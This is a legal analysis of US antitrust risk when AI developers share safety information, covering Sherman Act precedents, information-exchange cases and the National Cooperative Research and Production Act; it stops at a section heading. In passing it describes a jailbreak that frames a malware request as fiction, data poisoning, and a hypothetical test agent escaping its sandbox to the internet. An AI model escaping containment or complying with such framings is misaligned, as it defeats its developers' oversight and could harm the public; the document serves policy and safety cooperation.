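# Antitrust risk when AI developers share safety information, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act

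## What AI developers want to share and what antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids separate firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models sell to the same customers, but each learns things about its models, and about the people who abuse them, that could help the others prevent harm. When competitors pass each other non-public information, directly or through a third party, lawyers call it an information exchange. Exchanges about safety are probably lawful in most cases, but each depends on its facts, and misjudging one can be very expensive. Congress has lowered the risk for some joint research, testing and production, chiefly through the National Cooperative Research and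 Production Act of 1993 (NCRPA).

### The information at stake

One established channel is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement on what they may tell one another. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope with the members' technical experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Developers have reason to share somewhat more than these categories cover.

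A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance a request for working malware presented as a scene in a novel. Developers build their models with similar methods and much of the same public text, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model has a fair chance of working on another's. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared repositories of jailbreaks, according to its February 2026 *Progress Update*. Developers also want to share information about other weaknesses, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material where a developer will collect training data.

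Companies also learn who is abusing their models, and how. If one company bans a group for using its chatbot to write emails impersonating a bank, the group can open accounts with a competitor the same day. The competitor would want to know the group's addresses and typical prompts. The Forum's category of threats covers attempts to break into models or manipulate them, so it does not obviously include a group that uses a chatbot as an ordinary paying customer.

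Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, attack computer systems, or act on its own beyond human control. A developer might learn, for example, that its model found and exploited a flaw in widely used software without human help. If the developer shared that result, a rival training a similarly capable model would know what to look for.

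Developers also want to share information about incidents and near misses. For example, an AI agent under test might escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which engineers run it, and reach the internet before anyone shuts it down. A law on incident reporting may not apply if the agent does no damage, but another company's test set-up may have the same security flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, argues that voluntary channels suit these lesser events better than mandatory reports to government, which need a clear threshold.

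Developers also want to share safety methods, which include ways of training a model to behave as intended and tests of whether the training worked. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models. In the legal survey *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes that such work reduces duplicated effort and helps catch problems that one company's testers might miss.

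Lawyers hesitate because a safety finding is also information about a product. A report on a dangerous-capability test of an unreleased model discloses that the model exists, indicates roughly how capable it is, and may hint at when it will go on sale. A list of banned accounts identifies former customers. Information is competitively sensitive if it helps rivals predict or match each other's commercial conduct (prices, costs, customers, output, release dates). Competitors who hold such information about each other may compete less hard, even if they never discuss doing so. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, adds that access to an unreleased model could be enough for a competitor to infer market-sensitive facts. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise used only models already on the market, and Felstead speculates that fear of regulators may be the reason.

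The Frontier Model Forum responds by limiting both the subject of the information its members share and how they use it. Members may use what they receive only for defined purposes, including detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. For several of these purposes, the use must be solely for safety or security.

### Section 1 in outline

The U.S. *Sherman Act* prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business, since any contract restricts the people who sign it.

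Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate parties, which need not be signed. In the Justice Department's manual for its prosecutors, which Felstead quotes, the agreement is an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors, and is itself the offence, whether or not anyone has acted on it. A company that merely copies a competitor, such as a petrol station that raises its price after reading the sign across the road, has not made an agreement. Following a market leader can help a plaintiff argue that a hidden agreement exists, but in *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older statement that it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of one.

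Once there is an agreement, a court has two main ways of judging it. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever the justification, and no proof of harm is needed. Price fixing is the standard example. *Texas Industries* arose from a 1975 suit by a Louisiana construction firm against its supplier of ready-mix concrete, which it alleged had conspired with other local producers to raise prices. If concrete firms have done that, a court will not consider evidence that the prices were fair or that the industry was having a bad year. The per se rule also covers bid rigging, market division and, ordinarily, agreements between competitors to restrict output. The last category is the most likely to apply to AI developers who want to slow down together.

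Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal enforcers, uses a partnership as an example in its guide to the antitrust laws. Two plumbers who go into business together restrain trade in a sense, because they stop bidding against each other, but they can also take on jobs that neither could manage alone. If the town has twenty other plumbers, customers lose little and the partnership is almost certainly lawful. If the two are the only plumbers in the county, a court would need to know much more before deciding.

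In an antitrust case, only benefits to competition count, which tends to surprise people who come to the subject from AI safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and a defendant could not escape liability by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A developer that has restrained competition therefore cannot expect to win by showing that the restraint made the world safer. Its better arguments are that the exchange of information did little or no harm to competition, or that it led to better products.

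Those arguments look strong for most safety work. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such efforts would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. The reasoning is persuasive for sharing a jailbreak, which gives a competitor almost nothing to use in setting a price or choosing a launch date, but weaker for sharing test results on unreleased models. Court rulings on information exchanges in other industries bear directly on this difference.

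### Who can act, and what they can obtain

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC ("the agencies") enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A violation of Section 1 is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the fine above those limits, to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost. According to the FTC, prosecutors in practice keep criminal charges for deliberate and clear violations such as price fixing, so they are unlikely to prosecute an honest exchange of jailbreaks. The department can also bring a civil case and ask a court to stop the conduct. If the federal government was itself a victim, for example as a large buyer of AI services, the U.S. Code lets it sue for three times its loss.

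The FTC enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has held that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates that statute, so the FTC can challenge the same conduct, along with some that the Sherman Act does not cover. It often settles for a consent order, in which a company promises to stop without admitting that it broke the law. If the company doesn't settle, the commission can bring an administrative case before one of its own judges and issue a cease-and-desist order. A company that violates the order risks civil penalties.

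State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of people who live in their states and recover triple damages and legal costs if they win. They can also enforce their states' own antitrust laws.

Private plaintiffs, however, bring most antitrust suits. A US government paper in the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015) reports 844 private cases in federal courts in 2014, and yearly totals ranging from under 500 to over 1,300 over the preceding decade. Private plaintiffs can obtain damages and court orders against future conduct. They do not need the agencies' permission to sue, and an enforcer's reassurance does not bind them.

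On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

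### Why a private suit is so expensive to lose

A private plaintiff who proves an injury to "business or property" recovers treble damages, or three times the actual loss. Congress set the multiple high to encourage private parties to bring costly cases and to deter violations that the government might never find.

A winning plaintiff also recovers a reasonable attorney's fee from the defendant. A winning defendant cannot recover its own fees under this provision, even if the case was weak, though the NCRPA changes this for some joint ventures. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the proceeds and charge nothing if they lose, and a class action lets them combine claims far too small to bring individually, such as those over a monthly subscription. Under federal law, ordinarily only those who bought directly from a defendant can recover damages. Most states also let indirect buyers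 recover, which for an AI developer could include the customers of other businesses that build on its models.

Liability is also joint and several, so each member of a conspiracy owes the full damages. If four developers make an unlawful agreement that costs their customers $40 million, the trebled claim is $120 million. The customers may sue one developer alone and collect the full sum from it, even if it made only a small part of the sales. In *Texas Industries*, the concrete supplier was the only company sued, and it tried to make the other producers pay their share if it lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law gives an antitrust defendant no such right, and that only Congress could create one.

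This part of the law is the main worry for a small company in an exchange with much larger ones, because the small company could owe damages on its partners' sales as well as its own. Opponents of cost-sharing in *Texas Industries* thought this risk was a good deterrent and likened joining a conspiracy to Russian roulette. The U.S. Supreme Court also acknowledged that severe penalties may frighten businesses away from legitimate agreements. Congress has reduced this liability in a few cases. A cartel member that confesses under the Justice Department's leniency programme and helps the plaintiffs pays only its own share of the damages, untrebled, and the NCRPA limits the liability of some joint ventures to actual damages.

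### Telling a rival and agreeing with a rival

Setting up a regular information exchange is itself an agreement between companies, and the Forum's members signed theirs. Section 1 therefore applies to the arrangement, and a court could ask whether the information shared harms competition. But agreeing to share information is very different from agreeing on how each company will respond to it. The Forum's published terms limit what recipients may use the information for, and do not commit anyone to delay a model, withdraw a feature or refuse a customer.

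The subscribers' suit depends on the same distinction. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of the other three AI businesses publicly endorsed the proposals that day. The plaintiffs say the essay and endorsements amounted to a deal. Fortune reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

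In a simpler case, developer A finds that its new model gives real help with making a dangerous pathogen, and warns developer B. B runs the same test on its own model, gets the same result and delays its release. If B made that decision alone, the two companies have no agreement to delay, even though both models come out late. If they had instead agreed by telephone that neither would release until both had fixed the problem, that would be an agreement between competitors to restrict output, even though the test results, the delay and the motive would be the same. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to such an agreement.

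## Judging whether a particular exchange breaks the law

No statute lists what competitors may tell each other, so courts have developed the test through cases involving timber, cement, cardboard boxes, salaries and turkey. They consider whether the companies have an agreement, what information they exchange, how old and specific it is, who receives it, how concentrated the market is, why the companies share it, and whether they could share less. A Section 1 claim fails without an agreement. Courts weigh the other factors together, and a favorable one can offset an unfavorable one.

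### Which agreement the plaintiff alleges

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), Sotomayor, then a federal appeals judge, separated two claims that a plaintiff can bring over an exchange of information. The plaintiff may offer the exchange as evidence that the companies secretly agreed to fix prices, which would be illegal per se. Or the plaintiff may argue that the exchange itself restrained trade, even if nobody agreed on a price, in which case the court applies the rule of reason.

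Developers that join a safety exchange cannot deny that they agreed to share information, but they can avoid giving a plaintiff evidence for the per se claim. In *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), grocers and restaurant chains accused five turkey producers of cutting production together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claim about the information exchange but sent the per se claim against three of the producers to trial. No witness had admitted to an agreement and no document set one out, but the buyers had emails between competitors, accounts of industry committee meetings, and internal messages. A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes two phrases from the producers' documents, "do our part" and "industry discipline".

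The other two producers won, because knowing about competitors' cuts and profiting from them did not amount to joining in. The customers who had bought directly from the producers later settled, and the judge cancelled their October trial, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge OKs Direct Buyers' Last Turkey Deals, Striking Trial*.

An AI developer could create the same kind of evidence by accident. Suppose its staff join a call about dangerous-capability tests, and the next day an executive writes to colleagues that the company should do its part by holding a model back. Even if the call covered only test results, a jury could read the message as evidence of an agreement.

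### What the companies exchange

Two Supreme Court timber cases illustrate the ends of the range from unlawful to lawful exchanges. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Court ruled against hardwood producers who regularly updated one another on the smallest details of their business, opened their books to inspection by competitors and reported to an expert they jointly employed. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it upheld an exchange among flooring manufacturers who also reported the quantity, grade and price of what they sold, but whose association compiled the reports into information that differed little from what was already public.

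In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged or quoted particular customers, each expecting the same in return. They had no agreement to keep to any price, but the Supreme Court held that the exchange could violate Section 1 because it stabilised prices. As Sotomayor recounts, the ruling left lawyers unsure whether such exchanges were illegal per se. The Court settled in the 1970s that they are not. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), it noted that exchanging information can make a market more competitive, and told judges to look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

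The government's most important recent case concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data from the largest US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold it back to them in detailed reports. The Justice Department sued in 2023 over the exchange itself, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls a rare theory for the agencies. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing on the settlement, an exchange is riskier when the information concerns prices, output or costs, identifies particular companies, customers or products, or is recent. It is also riskier when the recipients trust the information, for instance because an outside firm audits it. This last factor is awkward for safety exchanges, because independent checks make test results more useful.

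The parties announced the settlement on 7 May 2026. Agri Stats will stop selling reports on prices, and will mostly stop reporting production and costs for individual companies and plants. Its remaining statistics must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflect a decision about production. The settlement needs the court's approval, which it does not appear to have received yet, but an interim order already requires Agri Stats to follow the terms.

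Information that looks technical can reveal a competitor's plans. The government's complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), uses the example of breeder chicks, the birds that will lay the eggs for future flocks. They start laying about six months after they arrive at a farm, so a producer that wants to expand needs more of them that far ahead. Agri Stats reported the numbers plant by plant, and its customer manual described them as useful for forecasting production. Safety work can reveal plans in a similar way. If a competitor learns that a developer has booked outside biologists to test a model in March, it can guess that the developer plans a spring release.

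Information does not become safe to share at any fixed age. The Justice Department notes that figures several months old may still be current in a business that renews its contracts once a year. A test result on an unreleased model stays sensitive until the model goes on sale. Waiting would also defeat much of the purpose of sharing, because attackers can use a jailbreak on other companies' models long before 45 days have passed. Developers who need to share quickly have to protect themselves by leaving out commercial detail.

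Averages also offer less protection in a small industry. Suppose two developers give a third party their yearly safety spending, $30 million and $50 million, and the third party reports the average, $40 million. Either developer can double the average and subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With five developers, the same method gives only the combined spending of the other four. The Justice Department has argued in private lawsuits over pork and frozen potatoes that combining or anonymising data does not by itself make an exchange lawful (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

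### Who receives it, and in what market

Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to supermarkets and restaurants, which left them bargaining with processors that knew much more than they did. When announcing the settlement, the acting head of the Antitrust Division said it was a red flag if companies thought information too sensitive for the wider market but shared it with their closest competitors. Developers who exchange jailbreaks do the same, though they have a better reason than the meat processors had, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But that reason does not justify excluding a smaller developer whose model is equally vulnerable. An exchange that admits any developer able to keep the material secure is easier to defend than one that admits only the largest.

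Sharing information through software also carries antitrust risk. The government accused RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, of using landlords' private data to align prices. The settlement bars the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents (Justice Department, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). RealPage must also stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) records a consent judgment against one of the landlords. An AI developer would run the same risk if its pricing software drew on confidential reports from competitors, even if no employee read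 them.

An exchange carries more antitrust risk if its members control most of the market. In *Todd*, an Exxon employee sued 14 oil companies that together had 80–90% of the industry's revenue. They pooled detailed data on the pay of managers and professionals through a consultant, sometimes in sets covering only three companies, and discussed future salary budgets at regular meetings. The trial court dismissed the suit, partly because an oil company's lawyer or accountant could find work in another industry, which meant the companies' share of the market might be much smaller. The appeals court revived it. Sotomayor reasoned that the companies' decision to collect salaries mainly from one another was some evidence that they saw their industry as a separate market.

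AI developers could face the same argument if they limit an exchange to companies with the most capable models. A plaintiff can say that these companies recognise one another as the real competition. The developers would reply that many customers can switch to cheaper models from companies outside the group. Sotomayor added that a plaintiff who proves actual harm to competition does not have to prove a particular market share.

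### Why they share it, and whether less would do

In *Gypsum*, wallboard manufacturers telephoned one another to check what price a competitor had offered a customer. They said they did so to comply with a separate law on price discrimination. The case was criminal, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove intent. In a civil case, an anticompetitive effect is enough. A good motive may therefore keep a developer's staff out of prison, but it is no defense in a civil case if the exchange raises prices.

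Motive still matters as evidence, because it helps a court predict what the companies will do with the information. Agri Stats described its aim as increasing the profitability of all participants, and its account managers advised processors which prices to raise. A written safety purpose helps the companies' case if the information they share matches it. If a report on a jailbreak also includes the number of business customers who complained and the contracts at risk, those details don't help a competitor defend against the jailbreak, and a plaintiff will ask why the company shared them.

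### The cement makers and their dishonest customers

The closest precedent for sharing information about abusive customers is *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered an association of 19 companies. A builder could reserve cement from them for a particular project at a maximum price, and would pay less if the market fell. The contract entitled the builder only to what the project needed. But since a reservation cost nothing, some builders reserved the full amount from several manufacturers, and could take the surplus if prices rose.

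The manufacturers began reporting these contracts to their association, including each customer's name and address. The association sent inspectors to building sites to find out how much cement each job used, and passed the results to every member. In 1920 it found 1,392 contracts inflated by a total of more than 3.5 million barrels, and members cancelled about 2 million of those barrels. Members also received monthly lists of customers whose bills were at least two months overdue, showing the amount owed and any explanation, such as a dispute over the bill. The lists carried no comments on the names.

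The Court ruled for the manufacturers. It held that sellers may collect and share information that lets them prevent fraud, as long as they remain "free to act upon or not as they choose". It accepted that most sellers would act on such information. The government had not alleged any agreement to refuse deliveries or deny credit. The association had also been careful to have its lawyer at every meeting and to keep a full record that the government could read.

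Sharing the identities of accounts that abuse AI models closely resembles this arrangement. Users banned by one developer can move to another because it cannot see the first one's records, and the builders likewise took advantage of sellers' inability to see one another's records. In both cases the shared information concerns a customer's misconduct, and competitors learn little from it about the seller's prices or plans.

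The comparison is weaker in other respects. The builders were cheating the manufacturers, whereas a person who uses a chatbot to write malware mainly harms outsiders. To rely on the comparison, a developer would need to argue that the user also deceived it, for example by using a false name or a stolen payment card, or by accepting terms of use with no intention of keeping them. Abuse can also be harder to verify, because the inspectors could count barrels at a building site, but a developer often infers abuse from a pattern of prompts and sometimes gets it wrong. Finally, a builder lost only cement it had no right to under the contract, while a customer listed by mistake could lose access to every leading model at once.

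In the same ruling, the Court let the manufacturers exchange figures for each company's production and stocks, along with prices from closed contracts. That part of the ruling is risky for developers to rely on, because *Container Corporation* and the Agri Stats settlement suggest that a modern court, and certainly the Justice Department, would treat such an exchange much more harshly.

### How a ban list becomes a boycott

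In a group boycott, competitors agree not to deal with a particular customer, supplier or rival. Some boycotts are illegal per se. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said that this rule had generally been limited to firms with market power that cut off suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. A joint ban on people who write malware would probably fall outside the rule, and a court would weigh its effects instead. The developers would still be in a much worse position than if they had no joint ban to defend.

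A shared list of accounts turns into a boycott when the developers agree on what to do about them. If developer A reports an account, and developer B checks its own records and closes a matching one, B has made its own decision. But if all the developers promise to close every account on the list, they have agreed to refuse customers. It would make little difference that the customers deserved it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that they could not jointly punish the shops even if the copying was unlawful.

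A plaintiff can prove an agreement without a written promise. In an older case discussed by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy manufacturers to restrict sales to warehouse clubs and assured each that the others would do the same. That was enough to show an agreement among the manufacturers. The turkey buyers made the same argument about Agri Stats and failed, because Agri Stats had neither demanded higher prices nor given any such assurance. An organisation that runs a list of abusive accounts should therefore avoid telling one developer that all the others have already banned an account, or asking why it has not followed them, because its role would then start to resemble that of Toys "R" Us.

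A small security firm might test chatbots for flaws on behalf of banks. Because its prompts look like an attacker's, one developer might ban it by mistake and put it on the list. If five other developers then closed its accounts automatically, the firm would have no product left to sell, and it could sue for treble damages over its lost income. The legal risk is greater if the banned customer is also a competitor. Developers ban accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to give it similar abilities. A list of those accounts would name companies trying to compete with the developers who share the list.

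Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy publication ProMarket, also sees a boycott risk in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to a powerful model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Singh argues that the arrangement could count as a joint refusal to deal with the companies left out, such as smaller cybersecurity firms. This argument seems weak if Anthropic alone chose the participants, since a company may ordinarily decide for itself whom to supply. It would be much stronger if the participants helped decide to exclude their competitors.

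### Who has to prove what

Under the rule of reason, the duty to produce proof passes back and forth. The NCRPA guarantees this test for joint ventures that qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out the steps as the Supreme Court framed them in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

- The plaintiff must show that the exchange did substantial harm to competition in a defined market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof is market power plus some evidence that the exchange harms competition.
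- If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the exchange had a benefit for competition.
- If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way.

In federal courts in California, where the chatbot subscribers have sued, a plaintiff who fails at the last step may still win. The appeals court for that region held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that the judge must still weigh the harm against the benefit.

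Many plaintiffs fail at the first step, as the turkey buyers did. Agri Stats reports reached 80–95% of the industry, and the buyers' experts explained how a producer could use them to work out a competitor's price. But the buyers had little evidence that any producer had done so. They devoted only five pages of a 60-page brief to the claim and did not explain how their experts' statistics on turkey production applied to it.

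Other plaintiffs have had more success with claims over the same company's reports. In a case about pork, buyers showed that processors had tried to identify the competitors behind the anonymous figures and succeeded about 60% of the time. The judge let that claim proceed, and also refused to dismiss the government's case before trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The Justice Department had the kind of direct proof that the turkey buyers lacked. Its economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that Agri Stats marked as low as to cut prices it marked as high. After processors stopped using the service, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after accounting for other causes.

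A plaintiff challenging an exchange of jailbreaks would struggle to find anything similar. If the companies had exchanged results from unreleased models, the plaintiff could look for delayed launches or dropped features shortly after a competitor's report arrived. Records of who saw each report and what they did next would then be important to both sides.

A defendant can also take years to win. The plaintiff in *Todd* needed only plausible allegations to survive an early motion to dismiss. The turkey buyers had to produce evidence, but only after a long period of gathering documents and testimony. They sued in 2019, and the producers defeated the information-exchange claim in July 2026.

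### Safety as an excuse and safety as quality

A developer that reaches the second step must identify a benefit to competition, and under *Professional Engineers* public safety alone does not count as one. The engineers in that case had agreed not to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The Supreme Court did not consider whether price competition would make buildings unsafe, and it warned that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

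Developers can still make a different argument about safety, which is that sharing information improves their products. Customers want models that resist attackers. A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, does not want a stranger to talk the chatbot into revealing account details. If developers share jailbreaks, each can sell a more secure chatbot while still competing over price, speed and everything else. A court can count that improvement as a benefit. But if developers agree to release fewer models because racing is dangerous, they are making the engineers' argument.

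The quality argument is weaker for the gravest risks. A person who might die in an engineered epidemic is usually not the developer's customer in any relevant sense, and most customers would not notice if a model became worse at designing pathogens. Some, such as a biologist whose legitimate questions the model now refuses, would see a loss of quality. Developers who share this kind of finding would do better to argue that the exchange did no substantial harm to competition, because then they would not have to justify it. They can make that argument only if they kept plans and commercial details out of what they shared.

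### Seven items compared

No court appears to have ruled on AI developers sharing any of the following items, so the ratings are estimates based on the cases above. Each rating assumes that large developers share the item privately with one another.

| Item | Risk | Reason | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Low | It says almost nothing about prices, customers or plans. | The prompt, its effect and a possible fix, without sales figures or the names of unreleased models |
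| An attacker's account identifiers | Low to moderate | They concern misconduct, as in *Cement Manufacturers*, but a joint response could be a boycott. | Identifiers, evidence and date, with no advice to ban and a way to correct mistakes |
| A biological-risk test result on an unreleased model | Moderate to high | It shows that the model exists, how capable it is and perhaps when it will launch. | The test itself and a general warning, with the score held back until release |
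| A safety method | Low to moderate | It reveals little about sales, but a duty to adopt it would limit competition over safety. | Open publication, or sharing that leaves each company free to ignore it |
| The safety team's computing budget | Moderate to high | It is a cost, and may reveal the timing and size of the next model. | The computing power that one particular test requires |
| A planned release date | High | It tells competitors about future output. | Nothing until the public announcement |
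| A price | High | It is the information most likely to soften competition. | Nothing beyond the public price list |

Context can make an item more or less sensitive. A jailbreak report is more sensitive if it names a model unknown outside the company. A price becomes harmless once any customer can look it up. In a decree that followed the RealPage settlement, the Justice Department treats the asking rent that a landlord gives to any genuine prospective tenant as public. It does not treat competitively sensitive information that competitors obtain from each other as public unless the general public can readily get it too.

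A less obvious risk is that sharing safety methods could discourage companies from developing new ones. The Justice Department observes that when competitors can see each other's most efficient practices, the weaker ones improve, but all of them have less reason to invest in new ideas that others will immediately copy. A developer that advertises its models as the safest might spend less on safety research if it had to share every result. Letting each company choose which methods to contribute avoids most of this problem.

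The test result on an unreleased model is the hardest item, because the details that make it sensitive also make it useful. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help with making a pathogen, and a competitor may be weeks from releasing something similar. The developer can send the competitor the test questions and scoring method, and warn that current training techniques can produce a model that does dangerously well on them. The competitor can then test its own model without learning the developer's score or launch plans, though it also won't learn how serious the original finding was.

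## Deciding whether a collaboration qualifies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* gives some collaborations more certainty than the case law does. It guarantees the rule of reason for companies in a qualifying joint venture, and it lowers their possible damages if they notify the agencies. To get the guarantee, the collaboration must have a purpose listed in the Act, its activities must fall outside eight exclusions, and the companies must be making or performing a contract to carry out the venture.

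### What Congress wanted

Congress passed the original law, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, because it feared that American companies were falling behind foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. It covered only research and development. Wright recounts in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1986) that supporters blamed the threat of treble damages for a shortage of joint research. One law firm had threatened to sue the members of a new computer research venture, whose owners included Boeing and Kodak. But Justice Department officials could not name a venture that antitrust fears had prevented, and the department had never challenged a pure research venture. The bill passed the House 417–0 and the Senate 97–0.

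In the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, Congress extended the law to joint production and gave it its current name. Congress found that people may have wrongly believed that antitrust law hindered useful cooperation. In 2004, Congress added protection for organisations that write technical standards.

Congress presented the 1984 law as a clarification. Wright agrees that it largely codified existing doctrine, although the limit on damages was new. Companies should therefore not expect a court to read the Act as permission for conduct that was previously unlawful.

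### The purposes that qualify

A joint venture under the Act is a group of activities by two or more persons, which can be companies, for one or more of these purposes:

- Theoretical analysis, experimentation or systematic study. Researchers from two companies might investigate why models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.
- Developing or testing basic engineering techniques, such as a training method that makes models harder to jailbreak.
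- Turning findings into something practical for experiment or demonstration, including building and testing prototypes. An example is a trial version of a filter that blocks questions about pathogens.
- Producing a product, process or service, such as a finished filter.
- Testing in connection with something the venture itself produces.
- The "collection, exchange, and analysis" of research or production information, such as the results of safety tests.

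The companies may keep the work confidential, apply for patents and license the results.

Experimentation is the most useful category for AI safety, because most evaluations of a model are experiments. The separate category for production testing is much narrower. If two developers test each other's commercial models, they are not testing something their venture produced, so they need to rely on experimentation or study.

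Felstead also cites the clause on prototypes, which mentions the testing of "models". The word presumably meant physical mock-ups in a 1984 law, but a court could reasonably treat an unreleased AI model as a prototype. But the clause covers only experimental and demonstration purposes, so it fits an early research model better than one in its final checks before launch.

A plaintiff could argue that the "and" in the information category means a venture must collect, exchange and analyse information, so passing it on would not be enough. Developers can avoid this argument by analysing some of the material together, for example by working out why a set of jailbreaks succeeds.

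The other problem is that Congress did not define "research or production information." A jailbreak that a company's testers found fits easily. Details of the payment card an attacker used to open an account fit less well, because they are a business record about a customer. Congress added "or production" in 1993, and a developer could argue that running a chatbot service is a form of production. A plaintiff would reply that the surrounding categories all concern technical work.

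### The eight exclusions

Some activities do not count as part of a joint venture even if they serve a listed purpose. The table paraphrases these exclusions.

| | Excluded activity | Example among AI developers | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | While testing a filter, two developers disclose how much revenue their chatbots earn | Information the project reasonably requires, such as the cost of a test they are splitting |
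| 2 | Agreeing on how a member markets, distributes or supplies any product | Each promises not to offer a new model to consumers before the summer | Sharing the venture's product among members, and licensing inventions it developed |
| 3 | Restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of outside inventions, or members' other research | Members promise not to study jailbreaks outside the project | Limits reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential material or the project's results |
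| 4 | Dividing a market | One developer takes hospitals and the other takes banks | None |
| 5 | Exchanging information about members' own production | Members disclose the size and timing of their next training runs | Information the project reasonably requires, such as a detail needed to interpret a test |
| 6 | Agreeing on members' own production | Members promise not to train models above a certain size | None |
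| 7 | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | Members use an existing data centre to run a joint filtering service like those already on sale | Production of a new product or technology |
| 8 | Restricting or requiring members' other activities | Members must stop working with an outside auditor | Limits the project reasonably requires, such as keeping test questions secret |

The exceptions let developers exchange even sensitive information if their project reasonably requires it, but give them almost no freedom to make promises about their own production or sales. Such a promise does not fall within the Act just because it is necessary for safety.

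The exclusion for supplying products is broad, covering any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a member's supply. Suppose several companies develop a safety filter together and each promises to install it in its own chatbot. The promise withholds nothing from customers, but it still sets a requirement for the products the companies supply. They would face less legal risk if each decided for itself whether to use the filter.

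An excluded activity loses the Act's protection and is subject to ordinary antitrust law, but it is not necessarily illegal. Wright notes that a court may still judge it under the rule of reason.

It is less clear whether one excluded activity removes protection from the rest of the project. The definition leaves out "any activity specified" in the exclusions, and the most natural reading is that only that activity loses protection. On that reading, if researchers on a legitimate project exchanged launch dates over lunch, the exchange would be unprotected but the research would still qualify. However, Wright treated the consequences of mixing research with other activities as uncertain in 1986, and no court appears to have resolved the question. Developers therefore have good reason to put any commercial arrangement in a separate agreement.

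### Why the companies need a contract

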